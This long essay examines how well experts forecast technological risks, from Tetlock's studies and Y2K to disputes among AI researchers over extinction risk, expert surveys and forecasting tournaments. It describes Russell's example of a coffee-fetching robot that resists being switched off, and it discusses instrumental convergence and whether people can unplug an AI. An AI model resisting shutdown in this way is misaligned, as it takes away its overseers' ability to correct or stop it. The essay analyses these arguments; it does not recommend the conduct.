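According to CXO Advisory's summary of his book, Tetlock called people "hedgehogs" if they explained most things with one big idea, and "foxes" if they drew on many ideas and criticised their own. Foxes forecast better, both inside and outside their specialties. Hedgehogs who were specialists did notably badly on long-term questions, perhaps because detailed knowledge helped them build a convincing story.

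Knowledge can still help. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, notes that experts did badly but other people did worse, and simple algorithms beat both. Tetlock's outsiders were professionals in politics or economics judging another part of the subject, so their expertise was much more closely related to the questions than a programmer's is to predicting the fall of a government.

The result fits what Kahneman and Klein say about feedback. A specialist in Soviet politics sees few changes of regime and waits years for each one, so has little chance to develop an intuition that outsiders lack. Specialists in gut infections, like those at Falmouth, should have a clear advantage over outsiders. Long-range questions about the harm from a new technology are more like Tetlock's questions than like questions about gut infections.

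### An embankment and some invented terms

Engineers, like political scientists, can understate how wrong their predictions might be, despite working with materials such as soil and steel that obey stable laws. In the 1970s, Hynes and Vanmarcke asked leading soil engineers to predict the height at which a test embankment would fail and to give a range around their estimate. The ranges missed the result, even though the engineers were working inside their own field.

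All the engineers were judging the same embankment, though, so one unusual feature of its soil could have misled them together, much as the same difficult cases caused several of Knight and Leveson's programs to fail. Their misses are therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than the same number of misses on separate embankments would be.

*When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), by the psychologists Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning, describes a more general source of overconfidence. The researchers asked people how well they knew various terms, some of them made up. People who thought they knew a lot about personal finance were more likely to claim knowledge of made-up financial terms, regardless of how much they actually knew about finance. Likewise, people who felt knowledgeable about biology tended to claim knowledge of made-up biology terms in particular.

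The participants could have been showing off, so in another experiment the researchers warned them that some of the terms were fictitious. The link between feeling knowledgeable and claiming too much knowledge remained. *Overclaiming* (Bownds, 2015) describes the experiment that best tests whether feeling knowledgeable causes people to overclaim. Participants who took an easy geography quiz felt more expert than those who took a hard one, and were more likely to say they recognised places that don't exist.

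Experts from neighbouring fields may therefore be more prone to this error when they regard the new technology as part of their own subject. A network administrator in 1991 who thought of viruses as a branch of networking, for example, might have been less careful than one who thought of them as a separate subject. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments tested whether people recognised terms, not whether they could judge a danger. Participants also faced no consequences for ticking the wrong box on a questionnaire, whereas a professional who gives bad advice may be held responsible for it.

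### Outsiders who solve problems

There is also good evidence that outsiders can succeed where specialists have failed. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solutions to scientific problems. The companies' own laboratories had already tried and failed to solve most of the problems, in some cases for years. Scientists in InnoCentive's network of up to 80,000 solved 49 of the 166 problems posted.

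Jeppesen and Lakhani asked people who had submitted solutions how far the problem was from their field of expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). They received 320 complete answers, 39 of them from winners. Each step away from the solver's own field raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent, or about 21 per cent over all six steps. If an insider had a 12 per cent chance of winning, a complete outsider would have a little over 14 per cent. The effect is small, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people who had worked in teams.

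But it would be remarkable even if outsiders only did no worse. One explanation is that the companies' chemists had already tried the obvious chemistry. Jeppesen and Lakhani mention a chemical engineering problem that a physicist solved with principles of electromagnetism. Nearly three-quarters of the winners based their entries at least partly on solutions they or others had already developed. Some people's skills did carry over in these contests, as Ballantyne's trespassers often claim theirs do.

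The contests could succeed even if most submissions failed. Each problem attracted about ten submissions on average, roughly 1,640 in all, and only 75 won. If each of ten submissions has a 5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 40 per cent. The company can then test them all and pay only for the one that works.

A government that asks ten outsiders whether a new technology is dangerous also gets ten answers, but it can't test them in a laboratory to find the right one. If it listens to one of the ten at random, it is no more likely to be right than if it had asked only that person. Jeppesen and Lakhani stress that a problem-solving contest needs clear criteria for a solution. Forecasts of harm rarely have such criteria until the harm has happened or enough years have passed without it.

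Some claims about risk can pass such a test, however. Cohen said a virus could take over a shared computer and then demonstrated it. Fritz Hager, the hospital physicist in Tyler, made the Therac-25 repeat its fault at will. When an outsider demonstrates one way for a system to fail, specialists can check it, whatever the outsider's training. They have much less to check when an outsider says that no such failure exists, because no single demonstration can establish that.

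### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation often say that it leads governments to act against many risks that aren't real. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined the examples these critics had given in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that they found 88 cases by searching the literature for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and by interviewing experts. Most of the cases came from a few books and articles.

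Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had imposed a measure against the suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence" that the risk wasn't there. They took "high confidence" to mean at least 67 per cent. Only four cases met both conditions.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
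| The alarm led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have raised another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were food irradiation, a disease of maize called Southern corn leaf blight, and swine flu. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Specialists had several theories about the timing of epidemics, all of which suggested that a major one was due. At a meeting with President Ford, the country's leading flu experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came, and the authorities stopped after vaccinating about 40 million people because of reports that the vaccine was causing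 a rare nerve disease.

Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given the science and the stakes. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. The people who overestimated the danger were influenza specialists, so the case isn't evidence about how experts judge risks outside their field.

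The review damages the critics' case, since almost a third of their supposed false alarms were real dangers, but it is much weaker as an estimate of how often alarms are false. Its rule about government action excludes the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. Yet large studies found no such link, so anyone who asserted it confidently was overstating a risk. The 32 undecided cases matter even more, because if all of them proved harmless, the false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or from 5 to 41 per cent of the list.

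The list also began with alarms that somebody had already called false, so it leaves out warnings that nobody disputed and false alarms that the critics missed. The American rules on K-12 bacteria aren't on it, though they would arguably meet the definition. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but they didn't collect missed warnings in the same way, so their count can't support the comparison. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

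### Yourdon's forecast for the year 2000

The 88 cases concern only health and the environment, so they don't include Y2K, one of the most expensive alarms of the period. To save storage, early programmers wrote years with two digits, so on 1 January 2000 a program might read "00" as 1900. A bank's computer working out the age of a 1998 loan would then subtract 98 from 0 and get minus 98 years instead of two.

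Programmers had known about the Y2K problem for a long time. Capers Jones, a software researcher who had worked at IBM, recalls in Columbia Engineering's *Y2K Oral History* that the company knew about it fairly early. He paid it little attention until the 1990s because software had other problems with dates too.

Edward Yourdon, a well-known American writer on software engineering, went to the other extreme. The computer scientist Peter Norvig quotes Yourdon's March 1998 prediction that more than a dozen American cities, including New York and Chicago, would "resemble Beirut" when the year 2000 began. Yourdon also expected the United States government to fail that day, and he had already moved from New York to rural New Mexico. He softened his position in October 1999.

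Yourdon's pessimism came partly from experience of software projects, which usually finish late. Stuart Umpleby traces the argument to research by the software engineer Barry Boehm, whose lesson was that projects finish late because they start late. Many organisations had started their Y2K repairs very late, and the deadline could not move. Progress reports were also unreliable. A manager with ten systems to repair might sign a contract for six and tell his superiors that 60 per cent of the work was done.

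This argument made it reasonable to expect many unfinished repairs, but even that prediction turned out to be wrong. *Reflection on Y2K* (Young, 2000) reports, from surveys of people involved, that companies which started late still usually finished before the deadline. They brought in many employees to help, and the fixed date probably focused people more than an ordinary deadline does. Repairing dates is also a more limited job than writing a new system, and managers could leave the least important programs until later.

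People who expected disaster also argued that small chances of failure add up. eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* describes how this reasoning made widespread failure seem inevitable. If a company has 1,000 systems, each with a one in 200 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is over 99 per cent. But the company should expect only about five failures, which it may cope with quite easily. Newspapers made a similar mistake about viruses when they treated a company with one infected PC as if all its PCs were infected.

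Even if thousands of programs had failed, cities would not necessarily have collapsed. That depended on how quickly people could switch to manual controls, repair the faults or do without the programs. Yourdon's experience of software projects gave him no special knowledge of power stations or city government, yet he was most confident about these.

There was a case for serious concern independent of Yourdon. A great many computers contained the same mistake, which could take effect in all of them at about the same time, so whole industries risked a common-cause failure. Martyn Thomas (2017), who led international Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte and later audited the work of Britain's air traffic control service, maintains that the danger was real.

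### Why so little happened

Organisations around the world checked, rewrote or replaced their software. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending at about $100 billion and cites a journalist's estimate of $500 billion for the world. Britain spent an estimated £20 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*.

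When the date changed, hundreds of faults appeared, but none caused serious disruption. Some American Medicare payments were late, and a spy satellite system worked less well for a time. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, in Communications of the ACM, mentions a video shop whose computer calculated that a tape had been out since 1900 and charged $91,250, or $2.50 a day for a hundred years.

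Comparison with countries that did less is the obvious way to tell whether the repairs worked or were mostly unnecessary. The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, points to Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999. A British task force had advised people not to travel to Italy or Germany around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Yet these countries had no more trouble than Britain or the United States. A bank's representative on an international Y2K group, quoted in *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*, said the question was "plaguing all of us, although some people won't admit it".

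Defenders of the repairs have several answers. Computer Weekly points out that the usual figure for Italian spending, £1.6 million, is misleadingly low because it covered only the running costs of the government's co-ordinating committee. Countries that started late could use the tools and experience of those that started early, and multinational companies repaired their own systems wherever they operated. Suppliers also sent corrected software all over the world, so The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that people who did nothing benefited from others' work. According to the Senate committee, nearly all of the more than 170 countries at a United Nations meeting had begun a serious national effort by June 1999.

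Some countries also did not report their failures. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had told an international centre they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. A national power cut would be harder to hide in this way than a minor fault.

Quiggin replies that Italy was full of computers, so a lack of technology can't explain why it escaped serious trouble. He adds that if a country could rely on repairs made elsewhere, Australia could have saved money by doing the same. This is a good argument about the last countries to act, but it doesn't show that everyone could have waited, because somebody had to write the corrections that the others used. Italy's experience shows only what happens when one country does little while its suppliers do a lot.

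Quiggin's evidence from before the date change is more persuasive. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, because many accounting systems deal with future dates. No critical failures were reported that year. If 20 had been due, each with a 35 per cent chance of occurring in 1999, the chance of seeing none that year would have been about one in 5,500. But organisations were repairing systems throughout the year, and accounting programs may not be a good guide to other systems, so this evidence supports a low estimate of the danger but doesn't prove that it was zero.

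The most alarming forecasts depended on embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and industrial controls. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of them would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times lower. Quiggin argues that there was a simple reason to doubt the earlier figure, because a device that needed the right date to work would already have been failing when a battery change reset its clock. People had extended a real problem with old business programs to almost anything that contained a chip.

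Neither side is neutral. The Senate committee was partly judging its own work when it called the spending justified, and Thomas had run a Y2K business. Quiggin had publicly doubted the threat in 1999 and so had a forecast to defend. His account of the incentives is still convincing. Managers faced little criticism for spending too much on repairs, since a January without failures would look like success, but they risked blame and perhaps a lawsuit if they spent too little and something broke. Umpleby reports that the manager of a large British project privately expected small effects but didn't tell senior managers, because he needed their support to get the changes made. His silence therefore didn't mean he agreed that the danger was great.

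Yourdon's forecast of March 1998 was overstated, since he gave no good reason to be so certain that cities would collapse. Repairing the most important systems was sensible, and even Quiggin recommends "a vigorous remediation effort" for those. He objects mainly to the money spent on other systems, most of which he thinks people could have repaired after they failed. He is probably right about many small businesses and office machines. The Senate committee's judgement is easier to accept for 1998 than for late 1999, when there was much better evidence about embedded chips.

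Nobody knows how much of the money spent on Y2K repairs was wasted, partly because governments hardly tried to find out. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, but its 17-page official account of the programme did not compare costs and benefits. Organisations could have learned a good deal by leaving a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired and counting the failures. For more important systems, engineers could have run the old program on a spare machine with the clock set forward and recorded what broke, how badly, and how long it took to fix.

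## What engineers and scientists have said about AI risk, 2014 to 2026

Engineers could test a computer for Y2K faults by setting its clock forward, but nobody can test AI systems that don't exist yet, so anyone judging their danger has to reason from systems they already know. In 2014 and 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the businessman Elon Musk and other prominent people outside the field warned that AI might one day threaten humanity. Several engineers who built AI systems replied that the fear was baseless.

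### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and helped start Google Brain, Google's deep-learning team, before becoming chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) listed an interview with him on 27 February 2015, in which he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on it yet.

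Ng also made a technical argument, which Splinter's *The case against killer robots* gives in full. Translation programs had been trained on far more paired English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added that almost all the value of deep learning came from examples labelled by hand, so the supply of labels limited it. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data, but said nobody could predict when it would come.

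This was a fair description of AI at the time, but the breakthrough came within a few years. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in ordinary, unlabelled text, and they now translate, hold conversations and write programs. Ng was right that nobody could predict when the breakthrough would come, but that was also a reason not to assume that human-level AI was centuries away.

Andrew Ng's conclusion hardly changed. In December 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, according to the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology. On 9 March 2016 he was using Mars in the comparison again (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). A year later he complained that talk of evil AI was hiding the more serious problem of lost jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business,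 2017). In December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century, and in September 2026 he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*).

A probability of one in 10 million over a century is about one in a billion per year. Such an estimate amounts to dismissing the risk, and it is very precise for an event nobody has observed. AECL's analysts had no better basis for estimating a four in a billion chance that the Therac-25's computer would select the wrong mode.

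Ng also accuses large companies of stoking fear to win publicity and rules that shut out competitors. The latest warnings spread after an Anthropic researcher resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Ng considers the warnings a campaign, but Constantin found that people were imitating each other rather than coordinating. Even if Ng is right about the companies' motives, the danger could still be real, since anti-virus firms also profited from exaggerating a real danger.

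### Rodney Brooks and Grady Booch

Rodney Brooks, a longtime MIT roboticist, co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014) is probably the best early case against worrying about AI. He wrote that the Roomba was perhaps the most independent robot in the world, but it didn't know that humans exist or that it was cleaning a house, and it treated a person like any other obstacle. He also argued that deep learning could tell whether a picture showed a cat but didn't know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and that it gave a machine no goals of its own.

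Brooks thought a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, enough insight into people to outwit them, and hands or tools that could outmanoeuvre theirs. He considered each of these much harder than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which engineers had only recently managed after a century of powered flight. He didn't think faster computers alone would help. He expected all this to take centuries, and said that with spectacular luck we might have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years.

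Brooks was right that recognising a cat is a long way from understanding one. He called the usual error *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (Brooks, 2015). If a person can do something, we can safely assume they can do related things, but the same assumption often fails for a machine. His timescale of a "few hundred years" has less support. In the 2015 essay he cites a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else, and concludes that "no one knows, they just guess". That applies equally to his own estimate.

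On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about cars, robots and spaceflight, and unlike most commentators, he has marked them every year since. In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he counted several more as correct. He had said electric cars wouldn't reach 30 per cent of American sales before 2027, and in 2025 they had less than 8.5 per cent. He had said no robot would be able to help elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028, and nobody has reliably demonstrated even one such task. He had also predicted no driverless taxi service with free choice of destination before 2032. Waymo's taxis look like one, but he doesn't count them because people can step in remotely.

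Brooks's prediction record is good, though it slightly overstates his accuracy, because a prediction of "not before 2028" counts as correct even if the event never happens. The record mostly covers physical machines, which he has spent his career building and selling. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) says he expected a new "next big thing" in AI from 2023 but had no idea it would be language models. He also recalls that in 2018 he nearly predicted Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies. He now urges himself to predict only in fields he knows. He still thinks language models need a lot of machinery around them to keep them "boxed in", most of which nobody has invented yet.

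Grady Booch is a software engineer who helped create the Unified Modeling Language, a standard way of drawing software designs. In his TED talk *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, filmed in November 2016, he argued that we will teach superintelligent systems rather than program them, and so they will learn our values. According to Philosophy Talk's *Should You Fear AI?*, he also said that engineers want to build simple brains for particular tasks, and that we can always unplug them.

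Engineers now teach AI systems much of their behaviour, as Booch expected, but many of them are also trying to build general systems rather than simple brains. His confidence that people can unplug an AI system assumes that they will know when to do it. In 2012, Knight Capital's staff could have switched off their servers at any moment, but the firm traded for about 45 minutes while they looked for the fault. In February 2026, Booch said on Oxide and Friends, a technology podcast, that he still wasn't worried about superintelligence, and that language models can't reason from evidence to a new explanation. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, he also rejected claims that month that software engineering, where he has decades of experience, would soon be fully automated.

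### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, answered arguments of this kind in November 2014, in a comment for the website Edge. He was worried that machines would become very good at achieving an objective that people had specified badly, not that they would become conscious or spiteful. A system that maximises one thing may push everything left out of its objective to an extreme.

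Russell later used the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. It doesn't need malice or a fear of death to do so. If Russell is right, Ng's point about sentience and Brooks's point about evil intent don't rule out the risk, although Brooks's doubts about AI's abilities are still relevant.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell thought AI research was less like Ng's example of overpopulation on Mars and more like planning to move everyone there without considering what they would breathe. Overpopulation would build up over generations, giving settlers time to deal with it, but a lack of air would kill them on arrival. Ng and Russell therefore disagree about how quickly the problem would develop, as well as when. Ng's advice to wait is sensible only if the problem will develop slowly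 enough for people to solve it once it appears.

Russell also recalls that in September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Within about a day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that a top expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but Russell chose it because Rutherford was wrong. Experts who doubted that fusion power was imminent, by contrast, have been right for decades.

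### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In 2015 he told the *New Yorker* that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, but he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070. When he left Google in May 2023, he said he had thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more and no longer believed that. One reason was that many copies of a digital model can share what each learns, which human brains can't do.

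Bengio signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That August he wrote that he had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years without taking them seriously enough. He thought this was partly because it is painful to believe that one's own work might do great harm. LeCun still thinks the danger is negligible.

Hinton's estimate of the risk from AI depends on whether he takes account of colleagues who disagree with him. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says he personally puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 50 per cent. In December 2024 he publicly put it at 10 to 20 per cent within 30 years, and he has explained that this lower figure allows for his colleagues' views. This is sensible, since he can't test his own opinion,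 but a newspaper can make him sound several times more or less alarmed by choosing which figure to print.

Their change of mind carries some weight because both men had good reason to think well of deep learning and explained why they changed their views. It is better evidence about the speed of AI progress, which they had followed closely, than about whether a more capable system would escape control.

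### Hinton on radiologists

Hinton also made a famous overstatement about radiology. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

The ten years in Hinton's forecast have now passed. In May 2025 the *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

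Geoffrey Hinton knew better than almost anyone how fast neural networks were improving at recognising images, but he was an outsider to the rest of a radiologist's work. Radiologists also choose which scan to do, discuss results with other doctors and carry out procedures. If reading images takes 40 per cent of their time and software halves that, each radiologist can handle 25 per cent more patients. If the number of scans also rises by 25 per cent, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, there would now be a serious shortage.

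The forecast is a good example of an error Brooks has described. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he argued that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of hype, wide adoption and economic change. He wrote that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that reshaping an economy takes more than 50. When a reader suggested that these periods might be getting shorter, he replied that people had thought so every time.

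Hinton's mistake is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts that AI will soon replace a whole profession. It is a weaker reason to doubt his warning about losing control, because software can cause harm without anyone deciding to adopt it. The Slammer worm, for example, infected most vulnerable machines within minutes.

### What AI researchers know about AI safety

Prominent people tend to have unusual views, so researchers have also surveyed AI experts more broadly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, mostly academics. About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's summary rounds this to 78), and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate such risks. A risk can deserve concern and still be overstated, and at least a fifth of respondents must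 have agreed with both statements.

Many experts didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. One of its central ideas is instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to share some sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Russell's coffee robot is an example. Only 21 per cent of the experts knew the term well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The summary incorrectly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of the term.

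Experts who knew AI safety terms were more worried. One of these terms was scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts familiar with it, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

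That is possible, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. A person's job could also explain both the worry and the familiarity with the terms. About one in ten of the respondents were safety researchers, who need to know the terms and probably chose the work because they were worried. Only about 26 respondents were familiar with scalable oversight, so 15 per cent of them is about four people. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers and none of those ten agreed, the four would come from the other 16, a rate of 25 per cent.

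The link was also fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, and so accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. A sceptic could use the survey to argue the opposite, because the most worried experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three warned about technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed people's views. The warnings might have had more effect if scepticism came mainly from a lack of information. But a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for knowing a field, and only 87 people reached this part of the study.

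### One worry or a probability

The two largest surveys seem to contradict each other. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Half of them answered 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But when a group at University College London asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?", very few mentioned extinction, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026).

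| | AI Impacts | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| When people answered | Autumn 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260, of whom 3,718 answered the open question |
| Form of the question | Give a probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Name the one thing that worries you most |
| Main result | Half said 5 per cent or more | 3.4 per cent named existential risk |

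In the UCL survey, 10.6 per cent named malicious use, 9.9 per cent other misuse and 8.8 per cent misinformation. The 3.4 per cent for existential risk is a narrow count that leaves out the 4.0 per cent who named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will do what people want and stay under their control. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story". Adding the answers about advanced AI, general safety and human disempowerment gives at most 12 per cent.

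A researcher could give both kinds of answer without contradiction. Someone who is certain that criminals will misuse AI, and puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, might well name criminals as the main worry. The UCL question shows what comes to mind first, so the other 96 per cent may still think extinction possible. The AI Impacts question produces a number even from people who had never considered the matter.

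A 5 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Anyone who took that figure literally would have a strong reason to put extinction first. Few researchers did, which suggests that many don't treat their probability as a settled belief. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey and doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. He also objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is still important to know whether most researchers are concerned.

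Answers to AI Impacts' survey depended heavily on wording. AI Impacts gave different people different versions of the extinction question, and the median answer was 5 per cent when the question covered any advance in AI, but 10 per cent when it covered only a failure to control AI. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. The researchers surveyed also gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. It is hard to see why these two events, though not identical, should be 69 years apart.

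The UCL question has its own bias, because asking for one worry favours problems that people already see around them. Both surveys also had low response rates and are more than two years old. They are good evidence that AI researchers disagree and that few were preoccupied with extinction in 2024, but not of how likely extinction is.

### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 specialists, some of them in AI, and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting world events. They estimated the risks, argued in teams and then revised their estimates.

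The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, which is still 38,000 times higher than Ng's figure. Months of argument did little to close the gap between the two groups.

One of the tournament's shorter-term questions was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The median specialist said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. Across four questions about AI progress that now have answers, the institute found that specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 per cent, and superforecasters about 10 per cent.

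Both groups therefore underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But across all the questions resolved by then, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the best forecasters were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others. The specialists have earned more trust on the speed of AI progress, but not necessarily on its consequences. Many of the specialists had links to effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risks seriously, so other AI specialists might have given lower figures.

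In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the risk of human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model already matched such a team when testers tried it that spring. Epidemic risk was within the experts' own field, but most of them misjudged the progress of AI, a neighbouring one.

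In 2025, the institute also began surveying a panel of more than 300 experts, including economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies. In the first results, the median expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as electricity or the car did in the last century. Because the same people regularly answer new questions, their answers will gradually show which of them are well calibrated on AI.

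### Bug reports at curl

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Until January 2026, the project paid people who found security flaws in the program. In January 2024 he complained that people were using language models to write convincing reports of flaws that didn't exist. Volunteers had to read each report carefully before they could reject it. In 2025 he compared the volume of these reports to an attack on the project.

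That September a researcher sent him a long list of possible flaws found with AI tools, and many were real. Stenberg praised the tools publicly. But other people kept sending worthless reports, and he ended the payments in January 2026 to remove the incentive. By spring he was saying that good reports had mostly replaced the worthless ones, but that their volume was exhausting in a different way. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer of the Linux operating system, described a similar change that March.

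Stenberg's complaints were accurate when he made them. They were about careless use of the tools available then, and even in 2024 he expected better tools to come. Anyone who took the complaints as proof that AI couldn't find security flaws would have been wrong within two years.

He could change his mind quickly because he got the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary. Each report makes a specific claim about a piece of code, which a maintainer can usually check within hours or days. Neither Ng nor Hinton has had such feedback on extinction. A year without a catastrophe is consistent with both Ng's estimate of one in 10 million and Hinton's of 10 to 20 per cent over 30 years.

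### Who counts as an expert

In 2015 it was easy to present the dispute over AI risk as one between people who built AI and outsiders who didn't understand it. That became impossible once Hinton and Bengio joined those who were worried. In 2026, according to a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark, founders and chief scientists from the leading American AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

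The science writer Philip Ball, by contrast, argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Insiders have money and reputations at stake, but they also see new systems first, and the tournament's AI specialists predicted progress better than the generalists did. Ball's argument is more convincing for predictions about social consequences, such as Hinton's incorrect forecast about radiologists.

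O'Donovan and colleagues expect the people closest to a technology to be less certain about it than those one step away, much as Collins and Evans observed in other sciences. They believe their results support this. The range of worries in their survey shows that researchers disagree, but not how sure each of them is. Ng and Hinton are about as close to the technology as anyone, and neither sounds uncertain.

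The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats the disagreement itself as evidence that the field is immature. AI companies can train powerful systems without understanding how they work, which is a good reason not to be reassured by the lack of agreement. It would usually be reassuring, because physicists who still disagreed about the basic properties of matter, for example, could not have built a nuclear bomb. The disagreement doesn't show that the pessimists are right, and the website advises readers to judge the arguments for themselves.

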